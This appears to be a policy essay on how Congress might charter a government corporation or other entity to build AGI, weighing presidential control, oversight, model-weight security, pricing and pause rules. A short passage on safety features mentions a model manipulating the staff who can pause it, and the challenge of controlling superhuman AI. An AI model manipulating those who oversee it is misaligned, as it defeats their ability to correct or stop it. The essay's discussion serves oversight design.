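The weapons laboratories have one protection that TVA and the Postal Service lack. Each year their directors must report on whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable. The Energy Secretary must give those reports to the President unchanged, and the President must send them to Congress. A director who thought a weapon was faulty could therefore get that view to Congress even if the White House disliked it.

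A laboratory is poorly suited to selling anything because it is funded mostly through yearly appropriations and because federal rules bar it from using its privileged position to compete with private companies. It could build an AGI system, but the government would need another organization to offer it to the public.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose the laboratory model for AI companies that fail. They argue that if investors decide the companies can't earn a return, the government should take them over and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory. The computing side would work like a public water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. The public labs would keep the companies' staff,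 take no advertising and train only on properly licensed data. They would aim to be useful to society instead of pursuing AGI, a goal the writers call "fanciful."

They would also bring researchers' pay into line with civil service pay and let anyone unhappy with that leave. This would remove one of the main advantages of hiring a contractor. The computing half of their plan is more promising and looks a lot like the way TVA supplies local utilities.

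Their condition has not yet been met. Anthropic is preparing to sell more than $100 billion of shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to press reports cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Buying the company at that price would cost more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. A crash would make it much cheaper. But Schneier and Sanders think one likely cause of a crash is that free models are only months behind, and in that case the government would be paying for models close to those it could download for free.

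### A government corporation as a public option

Roosevelt presented TVA's electricity as a "yardstick" that would show what private utilities ought to charge. The utilities replied that TVA's cheap capital and lower taxes made the yardstick unfair. Supporters of a "public option" for AI similarly want a government-built model alongside private ones.

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal made the fullest case for a public system, though they did not specify a corporation. They want the government to own data centers, train its own models and hire its own experts so that it doesn't depend on a few companies. They argue that even a system with no commercial customers would help, because officials could bring work in-house when contractors made poor offers. They doubted that existing efforts were large enough. The Energy Department had asked for $455 million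 for its main AI initiative, slightly less than OpenAI plans to spend on compute in an average day.

Sitaraman and Pascal also want to regulate private AI firms like utilities, partly by separating chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers. A public corporation that built power plants, ran data centers and trained models would combine several of the businesses they want to keep apart. They could reply that the rule exists to stop private owners from abusing their position, but private labs that bought power or computing from the corporation would have the same complaint about a public supplier that competed with them.

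*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares public AI programs around the world and calls one approach "state-corporate fusion." In countries such as China, the state works through investment funds and companies it owns or influences. These companies can recruit abroad in ways the government often can't. A corporation like TVA falls between this approach and a public option that the government runs directly, because it can pay more than a department while the government still owns everything it builds.

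Critics doubt that the government could produce a good model. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, attacked the journalist Ezra Klein's version of the public option and predicted that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. He wrote that the government would have to compete for engineers with the richest companies in history while legislators fought over where to put the data centers.

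Both sides cite the failed launch of HealthCare.gov in 2013. Nighohossian treats it as proof that the government can't build software, while Sitaraman and Pascal blame contracting such work out. Private contractors built most of the site, but the federal agency in charge managed them badly, so the episode partly supports each view. It is a stronger argument against a department that buys its AI from contractors than against a corporation with its own engineers.

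The corporate form also addresses some of Nighohossian's other objections. A board could set pay and choose sites, although members of Congress would certainly lobby it. The corporate form does not address his complaint that whoever is in power would influence which sources the model treats as reliable and what values it has.

### Private companies with a public stake

Senator Sanders's bill would leave the labs as companies but give the public half of each. Firms with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The resulting fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent of its value each year, enough for more than $1,000 per person, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders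 Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

The government would get votes as well as money. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and choose directors for each company. These directors would have to pursue the commission's goals, such as worker welfare and public safety, even when that reduced the company's profits. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wants the public to have equal representation on each board.

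This plan spreads the gains more widely than any other in the debate, but it would raise no money to build AI because the companies would get nothing for the new shares. Investors who had just lost half their stake might hesitate to buy more. The plan could also reduce competition. The American Action Forum warns that one commission would have directors on the boards of rival companies, which antitrust law forbids for private individuals. The bill bans the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but the commission's directors would all be working toward the same goals.

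Other critics object to any public ownership. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that officials would favor some firms, and that firms would work harder at pleasing politicians than at improving their products. His strongest example is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer fears that officials with the same influence over an AI company would interfere with its models' output. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, argues that the government can't be a neutral regulator of a company it partly owns, because it also buys from that company, taxes it and may need to prosecute it.

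*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes in companies and objects mainly to how Trump has acquired them, with almost no public debate. The administration has announced deals with more than two dozen companies. Its 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel is now worth five times what the government paid. That gain shows that the public can profit, but it is weak evidence of whether the government is a good owner.

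Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes a compromise in which a separate public fund would hold a small stake with limited or no voting rights, and the companies would get no protection from regulators. This would avoid much of the conflict of interest, but it would address only the financial problem, because the public would have no say over AGI.

In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in January, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they will have difficulty passing AI legislation. Trump could also veto the bill.

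Bostrom's "AGI Corp" addresses the opposite worry, that the government will take too much. People and governments around the world would buy its shares, with any one country limited to perhaps 20 percent. The US government would promise not to nationalize the company, which would place some data centers abroad to make seizure harder. Private investors would fund it and staff could own stock, so it would raise money and recruit more easily than a government corporation.

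Bostrom argues that his plan would also be fairer to the rest of the world, since Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population. He calculates that if Americans owned the whole project in equal shares, the worldwide Gini coefficient of ownership, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for existing stock ownership. The difference favors his plan, but both figures describe extreme inequality, and most people own no stock.

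Bostrom's share classes could make control much more unequal than profits. In his example, each Class A share carries one vote and each Class C share carries 1,000, and founders might hold some Class C shares. If 1 percent of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, that 1 percent would carry about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only examples and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely too. But founders have rarely given up such shares willingly.

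### A company that several countries own

Intelsat, the satellite organization that Comsat managed, let the United States lead while giving its allies some power. According to Forethought, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes under the 1964 agreements and could never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members, so at least some European countries had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

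The countries reached their agreement two years after Congress passed the 1962 law. They moved this quickly partly because the United States negotiated with a small group of allies and put off the hardest questions. That left the United States in a weaker position later, when a new agreement capped its vote at 40 percent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls a work in progress, adapts this design. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The United States would get 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train advanced models of their own would get 10 percent, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent.

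A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, barely enough to pass a major decision.

However, companies would get profits but no votes, which could undo the protection. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to reach two-thirds without any ally. The requirement for the founders' separate approval would still stop it from acting alone, but the draft treaty text attached to the proposal leaves that requirement out.

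The proposal also has physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. In return, the United States would share the cost, secure its chip supply and perhaps attract foreign researchers who would not work for an American government project.

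In a multinational project, member countries would ban large training runs outside the project, and the project would contract the work to one or more companies. The author wants this monopoly mainly because a project with no close rivals could pause for a few months at a dangerous point without losing its lead. The author worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the same concentration of power that worries critics of a national project. Nine governments would also find it harder than one to keep secrets. An American President would have to accept foreign kill switches, which is very hard to imagine at present.

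### One chain of command or two vetoes

A President who wanted to use AGI to spy on opponents or stay in office illegally would need the people who control the model to cooperate. If a department ran the project, he could order them to help and dismiss those who refused. Bostrom warns that AGI could make coups easier by automating so much intelligence, police and military work that a leader would need fewer people to go along.

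He thinks a private company regulated by the government offers "a kind of dual veto." The company owns the model and can refuse government requests, while the government can stop the company from developing or selling something dangerous. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department could stop buying from the company and punish it in other ways, but it could not replace the company's board.

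A company's power to refuse the government can also look like a threat to democracy. Sitaraman and Pascal ask why one man should be able to undermine American policy in a major war, as they think Elon Musk could through his control of the Starlink satellite service in Ukraine. Musk and Anthropic used the same kind of power. Whether a private veto seems like a safeguard or a danger depends mostly on whether one fears the President or the company's owners more.

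Bostrom's design weakens the two vetoes. He expects AI to develop too fast for ordinary regulation, so he suggests putting officials inside the company or even forming a partnership with the government. He also allows for the government to subsidize the company and hold back its competitors, which would give the company strong reasons not to refuse the government anything. Two vetoes protect the public only when their holders want different things, and a friendly President and a founder with 91 percent of the votes might want the same thing.

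A wholly owned government corporation has its own board, staff and money, but the President could probably remove its directors at will, which would make it a weak second veto. It would still slow him down, because a President can replace a cabinet secretary with an acting official the same day, whereas Trump waited about nine months for a working board at TVA.

A nine-month delay is long in AI, but it only protects decisions that need the board's approval. If the chief executive can give a White House aide access to a model on his own authority, an empty board would make that easier, because nobody would be left to stop him. The independent board of a wholly owned corporation therefore provides a weak second veto at best, much weaker than a private company could offer.

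Half ownership could in principle provide a real check. Under the Sanders bill, the commission and the private shareholders would each have half of the votes, so neither could pass anything without some help from the other, but the government would need only a few allies among the shareholders. The bill's published summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, explains how commissioners get their seats but not how they can be removed. After *Slaughter*, the President could probably remove them too. Freedman argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that the ruling strengthens the case for independent verification of AI systems, which would not depend on keeping commissioners in office.

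Thierer would rely on competition instead, because many separate models are harder to control than one. A government corporation could coexist with that competition if private labs kept operating, as private utilities did after Congress created TVA. The President would then control one advanced model among several. But a corporation with rivals could not safely pause, and the ability to pause is the benefit Forethought most wants from a single project. If Congress gave the corporation a monopoly so that it could slow down, the weakness of its board would be a far more serious problem.

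### The forms compared

| | Department or military | Contractor-run laboratory | Government corporation | Private firms with a public stake, or AGI Corp | Multinational company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and money | Fast in an emergency; depends on yearly appropriations | Fast if the laboratory exists; depends on yearly appropriations | Slow to earn money, then has its own revenue and debt | Already operating; private capital | About two years to set up, on Intelsat's record; members share the cost |
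| Access to talent | Federal pay limits, unless it uses contractors | Better pay, with a cap on what the government reimburses | Can match high salaries but has no shares to offer | Best, because staff can own stock | Probably good, including foreign researchers |
| Control by the President | Direct | Through the department and its contract | Appoints the board and can probably remove it, with delay | Regulation and purchasing; commissioners too under the Sanders bill | Decides ordinary questions; needs allies for major ones |
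| Control by Congress | Strong, through yearly money | Strong, through yearly money | Weaker, mainly the charter and debt ceiling | Laws and taxes | Strongest when it approves the agreement and the money |
| Secrecy | Best | Good | Good for secret work, poor for public sales | Weaker, especially for listed companies | Hardest |
| Who gains | The government, and the public indirectly | The government; the contractor earns a fee | Customers and the Treasury | Shareholders, including the public where it owns a stake | Member countries and investors |

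The corporation does better than a department on talent and, once it has paying customers, on funding. It can also benefit the public more directly, by selling the product at low prices or returning money to the Treasury. It is only slightly more independent of the President and no better at keeping secrets, and it is clearly worse for anyone who wants Congress to vote on the project every year.

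The corporation has narrower advantages over a contractor-run laboratory. Both can avoid the civil service rules, so the corporation has an advantage in pay only if its board will pay far more than the government reimburses contractors. An existing laboratory could also start sooner. The corporation's clear advantages are that it can sell to the public and use the income to grow, while a laboratory would have to hand its model to someone else.

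The laboratory may limit presidential control slightly better than a government corporation would. Its operator hires the staff, and the weapons laboratories' annual reports show that Congress can give scientists a protected way to disagree. But the department can replace the operator when the contract ends, and the President controls the department.

A government corporation can do sensitive defense work. TVA's Watts Bar reactors irradiate the rods from which the Energy Department extracts tritium for nuclear weapons. TVA sells electricity from the same reactors to ordinary customers, and the department handles the weapons. Civilian and military work would be harder to separate in an AGI project, because the project might sell the public the same model it gave the military.

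## Which charter clauses would carry over to an AGI corporation

If Congress chartered an AGI corporation, congressional lawyers would probably start by copying from old charters. Some clauses would work unchanged, and many would need rewriting. A few would do harm, because Congress would grant broad powers while relying on protections that courts no longer enforce.

Four tests help sort the old charter clauses. Would the clause survive the June 2026 rulings on removal? Does it fit the cost of AGI, which averages about $171 billion a year for computing alone under OpenAI's plans? Would it still work if much of the project were secret? Would it hold if the President and the board wanted the same thing? The last test is the hardest to pass because most of the old clauses rely on a board that will sometimes resist the President. Charles Pinckney told the Constitutional Convention that an able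 council would thwart a President, while a President with a weak one would "shelter himself under their sanction," a remark the Supreme Court quoted in *Slaughter*. Directors the President can fire at will are likely to form a weak council.

The verdicts below assume that the government owns the whole corporation, which sells models to the public and also does some classified work.

### Money and public accounts

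Congress should narrow TVA's permission to spend its receipts before giving it to an AGI corporation. The permission doesn't depend on the directors' job security, but it would leave Congress with little control over a profitable corporation if the board and the President agreed on a dangerous plan. The AGI corporation's permission should therefore expire every five years and cover only listed purposes, such as research, computing, security and customer service.

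The debt ceiling also needs to change, because TVA's $30 billion is far too small. A dollar figure is better than a multiple of revenue, as long as it counts long-term leases and chip orders as debt and Congress resets it at each renewal. A multiple of revenue would raise the ceiling without a vote as the corporation's revenue grew.

A corporation with large profits might not borrow at all, so the charter also needs a limit on computing. The board could approve training runs up to a certain size, and only Congress could raise the limit. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used a similar measure, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A fixed number goes out of date because developers keep getting better models from the same computing. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse prefers "effective compute," which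 adjusts for such gains. But estimates of effective compute are much easier to dispute than a count of chip-hours, so Congress would do better to write the limit in chip-hours and revise it often.

TVA's duty to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission is worth keeping, because it applies whether or not the directors are independent. Congress could also require a few figures that investors don't usually ask for, including the amount of computing used for training, the number of copies of the model weights and the number of government accounts.

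### Directors, staff and watchdogs

An AGI charter should leave out the for-cause protection that the Postal Service's governors have. In *Cook* the Supreme Court set a high bar for removing a Federal Reserve governor, partly because the Federal Reserve sets its own budget and has privately owned regional banks. An AGI charter could copy the budget rule and perhaps even set up privately owned regional computing centers, but that probably wouldn't be enough to secure the same protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) treats the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that courts may look for precedents from the founding era, when Congress set up banks but nothing like an AI lab.

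Job protection doesn't guarantee that directors will resist the President. In August 2026 Krishnamoorthi (2026), a Democratic congressman from Illinois, urged the postal governors to dismiss Postmaster General David Steiner for carrying out President Trump's order on mail ballots. Steiner still had the job in September. Instead of protecting directors' jobs, the charter could require the President to send Congress his written reasons on the day he removes a director. Courts would probably uphold this requirement because it would not limit his power to remove directors.

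TVA's quorum rule, which requires five of nine directors, would need two changes in an AGI charter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies act, and Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority. The charter could therefore require seven votes to release a powerful new model. It would have to require all seven even when seats are vacant, because if the threshold were seven-ninths of the directors present, the President could meet it by firing dissenters.

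The second change would make it easier to stop work than to start it. Congressional Research Service lawyers warn that procedural rules can slow an agency or leave it unable to act. The corporation can tolerate delay in a release but not in an emergency response, so a single director should be able to halt a training run for a few days.

If no more than five directors could come from one party, as at the Postal Service, any seven votes would include at least two from outside the President's party. But he would choose those two directors too. The limit might also fail in court because, in the words of the official summary of *Slaughter*, Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work." Party limits also do little when seats are empty. Kanno-Youngs, Sella and Corasaniti reported that Trump filed his all-Republican nominations to the postal board four weeks before he signed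 the mail-ballot order.

TVA's holdover rule can carry over to an AGI corporation. A director whose term has expired may serve until a successor takes office, but not beyond the end of the session of Congress in which the term expired. Without this time limit, a President could keep friendly directors in place for years without sending the Senate a nominee.

The President and the board enforce TVA's merit rule on hiring, so an AGI corporation would need another way to enforce its own. Staff at ordinary agencies can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss that board's members too, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A better clause would let rejected applicants and dismissed employees sue in federal court, where judges have life tenure. It would protect people on the project's secret side less well than those on its public side, because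 judges would hesitate to question security clearance decisions.

Congress should drop Comsat's mixed board, even though it passes the removal test more easily than any other clause. The directors whom the President could not fire represented private shareholders, and a corporation wholly owned by the government has none. Giving private companies a few seats would bring in their conflicts of interest without giving them enough votes to stop a President.

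Limits on share ownership like Comsat's would matter to an AGI corporation only if a later Congress sold it. The 1962 law limited each shareholder to 10 percent of the voting shares, except for communications carriers, which together could own half. An AGI charter could adopt the 10 percent limit as the default for any future sale. It should not copy the carriers' exemption, because the big cloud providers would have the best claim to one today.

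The Postal Service's governors appoint its inspector general, and only seven of them acting together can remove one. This clause is a good model, but Congressional Research Service lawyers point out that *Slaughter* left open whether a President can directly remove an official whom an agency's leaders appointed. The clause would also need to change because an ordinary audit office would not know how to examine an AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the ones Congress created for Afghan reconstruction and the 2008 bank rescue, with technical staff who would try to show how the project's own safety methods could fail.

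A separate regulator like the Postal Regulatory Commission would need authority over releases instead of prices. It would still be a weak check because the President could probably fire its members too. It could also delay lawsuits. An appeals court in Washington threw out a 2020 injunction against Postal Service budget cuts because the plaintiffs should have gone to the commission first, according to Democracy Docket's *Federal appeals ruling sets worrying Postal Service precedent ahead of midterm elections*. An AGI charter should let anyone with a constitutional claim go straight to a judge.

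### Who could use the model, and at what price

The old charters differ on whom the corporation must serve. Under the TVA's charter, households and farms come first, and sales to industry are a secondary purpose meant to bring in enough revenue to keep household rates low. Comsat's charter required the FCC to ensure that all communications carriers could use the satellites on equal terms and at reasonable charges. In 1966 the FCC decided that Comsat should normally sell only to those carriers, so other customers, such as newspapers, generally had to buy satellite links through a company like AT&T.

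The Postal Service's duty is the broadest. It must serve all communities, can't discriminate unreasonably among customers, and can't close a small post office solely for losing money. It must carry sealed letters at one price throughout the country, and with few exceptions, nobody may open those letters without a warrant. Congress has never defined this duty of universal service in much detail. The monopoly Congress gave the Postal Service on ordinary letters and the use of mailboxes helps pay for that service.

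An AGI corporation could not copy the Postal Service's flat rate for letters. Carrying one letter costs roughly the same as carrying another, but a quick question to a model uses a tiny fraction of the computing needed for a week of automated research. A flat price per user would make light users subsidize heavy ones. The corporation could instead charge everyone, including federal agencies, the same published price for a given amount of computing on a given model.

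Universal access would mean a basic allowance that everyone could afford. Giving about 270 million American adults $5 of computing a month would cost roughly $16 billion a year, nearly a quarter of OpenAI's reported revenue and more than the Postal Service's debt limit. The corporation could cover this by charging other customers more only if they had no cheaper alternative. If it has no monopoly, Congress should fund the allowance through an appropriation and let the corporation reduce it if the money stops. The 1970 postal law allowed yearly payments for unprofitable public service, but the Postal Service has not received one since the early 1980s, so Congress can't assume that such payments will last.

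A general cap on prices would be a mistake because, unless taxpayers fund training, prices have to cover the cost of training the next model as well as running the current one. Critics of a public lab will want prices high enough to avoid undercutting private companies, and its supporters will want them low. The charter should let the board set the published price and forbid the corporation to sell below the cost of running the model, except through the allowance.

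The duty to serve everyone needs exceptions for dangerous uses. The Postal Service serves every address but refuses to carry explosives for anyone. Similarly, the corporation could offer its general model to all and require a license for functions that help with hacking or biological weapons. It should publish the criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let applicants appeal to a court. Because the corporation would be part of the government, it could not turn customers away for their opinions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask in writing before the Post Office would deliver foreign "communist political propaganda." Courts would probably also strike down a rule that made users register before asking about certain political ideas.

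The corporation's duty to serve customers should be stricter if it has less competition. If private labs kept operating, a customer it refused could go to one of them. If Congress made the corporation the only legal developer, a refusal would shut the customer out of the technology almost entirely, so the right of appeal would have to be much stronger.

Comsat's duty of equal access would need to cover timing as well as price. A company that got a new model three months before its rivals could gain more from the head start than from any discount. The corporation should therefore release each general model to all paying customers on the same day. It could make an exception for safety testers if they agreed not to use the model commercially.

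The rule requiring a warrant to open letters would be worth copying for conversations with a model, which can reveal more about a person than their mail does. Letter carriers can deliver mail without reading it, but an AI developer has good reason to scan conversations for attempts to make weapons. A workable clause might allow automated scanning for a published list of dangers and require a warrant before anyone passed a conversation to the police or the White House. If the program were secret, customers couldn't check whether the corporation was obeying the clause, so inspectors would need access to the scanning logs.

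Under the 1962 law, if the Secretary of State advised that a satellite link to a particular country was in the national interest, the FCC had to begin proceedings to require one. Forethought would offer cheap but restricted access to countries that agreed not to train advanced models. An American corporation could make a similar offer, but the President would control it and could use access to a vital technology to pressure allies as easily as to prevent a race.

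The table shows how the clauses would perform in their original form. "Yes" means a clause passes the test, including when the test barely applies to it.

| Old clause | Verdict | Survives the removal rulings | Fits the cost | Works under secrecy | Holds if President and board agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVA: spending from receipts | Change | Yes | Yes, with enough customers | Partly | No |
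| TVA: debt ceiling | Change | Yes | No | Yes | Only while it needs loans |
| TVA: merit rule | Change | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| TVA: quorum | Change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| TVA: holdover terms | Keep | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| TVA: SEC-style reporting | Keep | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Comsat: mixed board | Drop | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Comsat: share limits | Change | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
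| Comsat: equal access | Change | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| USPS: for-cause governors | Drop | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| USPS: inspector general | Change | Uncertain | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| USPS: separate regulator | Change | Only without job protection | Yes | Partly | No |
| USPS: universal service | Change | Yes | Only if Congress pays | No | Partly |

### Clauses the old charters lack

Most of the old clauses fail the last test, so the new ones should create obstacles that do not depend on the board. Model weights are the hardest asset to protect, because they can be copied quickly and the original stays intact. Forethought's plan would divide the encrypted weights among the founding countries, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A national project could similarly split the decryption key into seven parts, so that any five could rebuild it and any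 four would reveal nothing. The corporation could then lose two parts and still decrypt the model.

The choice of holders matters more than the mathematics. If all seven holders worked for the executive branch, the President could order them to cooperate. If the government held four parts and the universities and companies that ran the data centers held three, under contracts that barred them from helping with prohibited uses, the President would need at least one outsider's help. He could cancel the contracts, but the outsiders would still hold their parts. A holder could also refuse a lawful order, so a judge would need the power to compel a holder to cooperate.

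Split keys protect stored weights much better than weights in use. Once a data center has loaded a model, the people who control the machines can run it. The charter should therefore divide the computing among several operators and require two people to approve any copying of the weights, as the military does for access to nuclear weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse also discusses chips that would need a license to operate, but cites a RAND estimate that the technology may take several years to develop and deploy.

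Published limits on domestic and political use would apply even when the board and the President agreed to act together. The charter could ban the corporation from watching Americans without a court order, writing campaign material for officials, or training a model to be secretly loyal to anyone. Publishing a ban would not be enough. The 1947 law that created the Central Intelligence Agency denied it police powers and internal-security functions, yet its secret Operation CHAOS built files on about 7,200 Americans between 1967 and 1974.

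To enforce the limits, the corporation should log every use by a government account, and people it harmed should be able to sue. To do so, they would need to know that they had been harmed. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them or was about to. An AGI charter could therefore require an outside auditor to notify people whose rights the corporation had violated, though a judge might have to delay some notices during an investigation.

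Reports to Congress should go to leaders of both parties at the same time, because a majority that supports the President can ignore reports sent only to committee chairs. A 1928 law already lets any seven members of the main House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, demand information from an agency, but courts have not settled whether members can enforce it. An AGI charter could give the senior member from each party a clear right to sue for that information.

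Congress could go further and choose the auditor itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials chosen by Congress could investigate and publish information but could not enforce the law. The Court cited *Buckley* in *Slaughter* as evidence that not every office carries executive power. Party leaders in Congress could jointly appoint a monitor with access to the models, logs and data centers, and pay for the office from Congress's own budget. The monitor could not give orders, and the President could not remove the monitor. The President might still claim control over classified records, and the courts would have to decide.

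The Banks of the United States had twenty-year charters, which is too long for technology that changes this fast. Forethought's draft treaty treats its arrangement as interim and requires a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years is a sensible term for an AGI corporation's powers, but the corporation itself should not expire, because someone has to guard the model weights. When the Export-Import Bank's authority lapsed in July 2015, it stopped approving new loans for five months but kept managing the old ones. If an AGI corporation's powers lapsed, it could similarly stop training new models but keep serving customers on its existing ones for a year.

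An expiry date also creates a risk that Congress will let an AGI corporation's powers lapse at a bad time. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, by one vote in the House and the Vice President's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. The War of 1812 began the next year, and the government struggled to borrow without a national bank.

A bar on sale should also cover transactions with much the same effect, such as exclusive licenses, long leases and transfers to another agency. Congress set a precedent in 1986 when it barred officials from spending money even on studies of selling the federal power marketing agencies, such as Bonneville, without a specific new law. The clause would stop a President and a friendly board from selling the corporation on their own, but a later Congress could still authorize a sale.

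Finally, the charter should automatically limit what the corporation can do whenever its board lacks a quorum. The corporation could keep running its current models but could not train a larger one, release a new one, copy the weights or open new government accounts. A President who fired the directors would then also halt the corporation's most valuable work, which would give him a reason to keep them.

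### Safety rules for the project itself

These clauses limit people, but an AGI charter must also deal with the possibility that the system is dangerous even in well-meaning hands. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is the most useful source here, though it takes no position on whether such a project is wise. It lists four priorities but describes only three: finding out how hard it is to control AI smarter than people, keeping the option of abandoning the race, and planning early for what happens after AGI.

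Her seven safety features include systems for reporting danger and for pausing, a board with binding authority, and separate teams to audit the project and estimate its risks. The others are an office to track rival countries and plan for crises, an effort to develop ways to verify international agreements, and rules for letting AI do the project's research.

Her pause procedure is detailed enough to put into a charter. Any technical worker who suspected extreme danger could stop a training run through a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that it could not manipulate him. The worker might have an hour to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams, and the board would make the final decision. To limit sabotage, she would require more senior approval for longer pauses. Toyota similarly lets assembly-line workers halt production.

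The technical teams would present the board with a safety case at several checkpoints, including before training and before staff began using a new model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it. She admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and that her rules would therefore delay AGI.

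Congress should adopt the pause and checkpoint rules, but it can't rely on her board. She based the board on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and she wrote nine months before *Slaughter*. The board's power to stop a model now depends on directors whom the President can fire. Her report also excludes the risk of concentrated power, except in a crisis plan for an attempted coup by people inside the project. Under her plan, urgent warnings would go to the board, the executive branch and the internal teams, but not to Congress. The charter should also send them to both parties' leaders in Congress.

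Rules about how much research the project may hand to AI belong partly in the charter and partly with the board. Because people have to review the work, Congress could require a limit on how much AI may speed it up and let the board choose the number. The verification project could start immediately in a national laboratory, since it would not need access to the models and would be useful even if Congress never chartered the corporation.

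### Four cases

If a President fired all nine directors, the board would lose its quorum and the automatic limits would begin. He couldn't appoint acting directors, so the Senate would have to confirm replacements. Since changing its practice in 2025, the Senate can confirm large groups of nominees in a single vote, so if his party controlled it, replacing the directors might take weeks instead of nine months. In the meantime the chief executive, whom the President might be able to remove directly, would still control the existing models. The published limits, access logs and outside key holders would make misuse harder to carry out and easier to discover, but a determined President could probably use a model that was already running.

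Once the Senate had confirmed a President's new board, most of the limits would lift. Congress could add a 60-day waiting period before the new board's decisions on releases and training took effect, which would apply whenever a President had removed a majority of the directors. Members could use that time to hold hearings or pass a bill, which the President could veto. A clause that let a committee block the decisions directly would be unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

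If Congress cut off the money instead, the effect would depend on the corporation's age. In its early years it would rely on appropriations, so a shutdown would hurt it almost as much as it would hurt a department. Later, Congress could let its permission to spend expire. To prevent last-minute deals like those of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, the charter should freeze new contracts and licenses when that permission expires or when either house votes to close the corporation. It should also set aside a reserve to pay for guards, security staff and electricity while Congress decides what to do with the weights. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already requires power companies to set aside money to dismantle their reactors.

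The President could also deprive the corporation of money by refusing to request funding or approve its bonds, so any funding Congress had authorized should reach it automatically on fixed dates.

Profits would cause different problems. Suppose the corporation took in $250 billion in a year and spent $171 billion on computing and $30 billion on everything else. It would have $49 billion left, roughly twice NASA's yearly budget. The limit on training runs would stop the board from spending all of it on a much larger model. The Federal Reserve is a precedent for handling the rest. It sends the Treasury what it earns above its costs, and Congress has capped the surplus its regional banks can keep at $6.825 billion.

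Handing the surplus to the Treasury would keep the corporation from building its own fortune, but it would give Congress a stake in the corporation's growth. Members who relied on $49 billion a year would be slower to order a pause. Cutting prices or enlarging the basic allowance would spread the gains more widely and leave Congress less revenue to depend on, though it would hurt private competitors. The charter should probably split the surplus between the allowance and the Treasury by a fixed formula, because negotiating the split every year would give the board a chance to use the money to win political allies.

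The hardest case for any charter is misuse by the people in charge. If an engineer found a White House aide using a borrowed account to build profiles of the President's opponents, she would need the power to suspend the account and a safe way to report the misuse. Pausing a training run would not help, because the aide is using a finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews the complaint and a representative can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. That process suits technical disagreements, but in this case the panel might work for the people the engineer is accusing.

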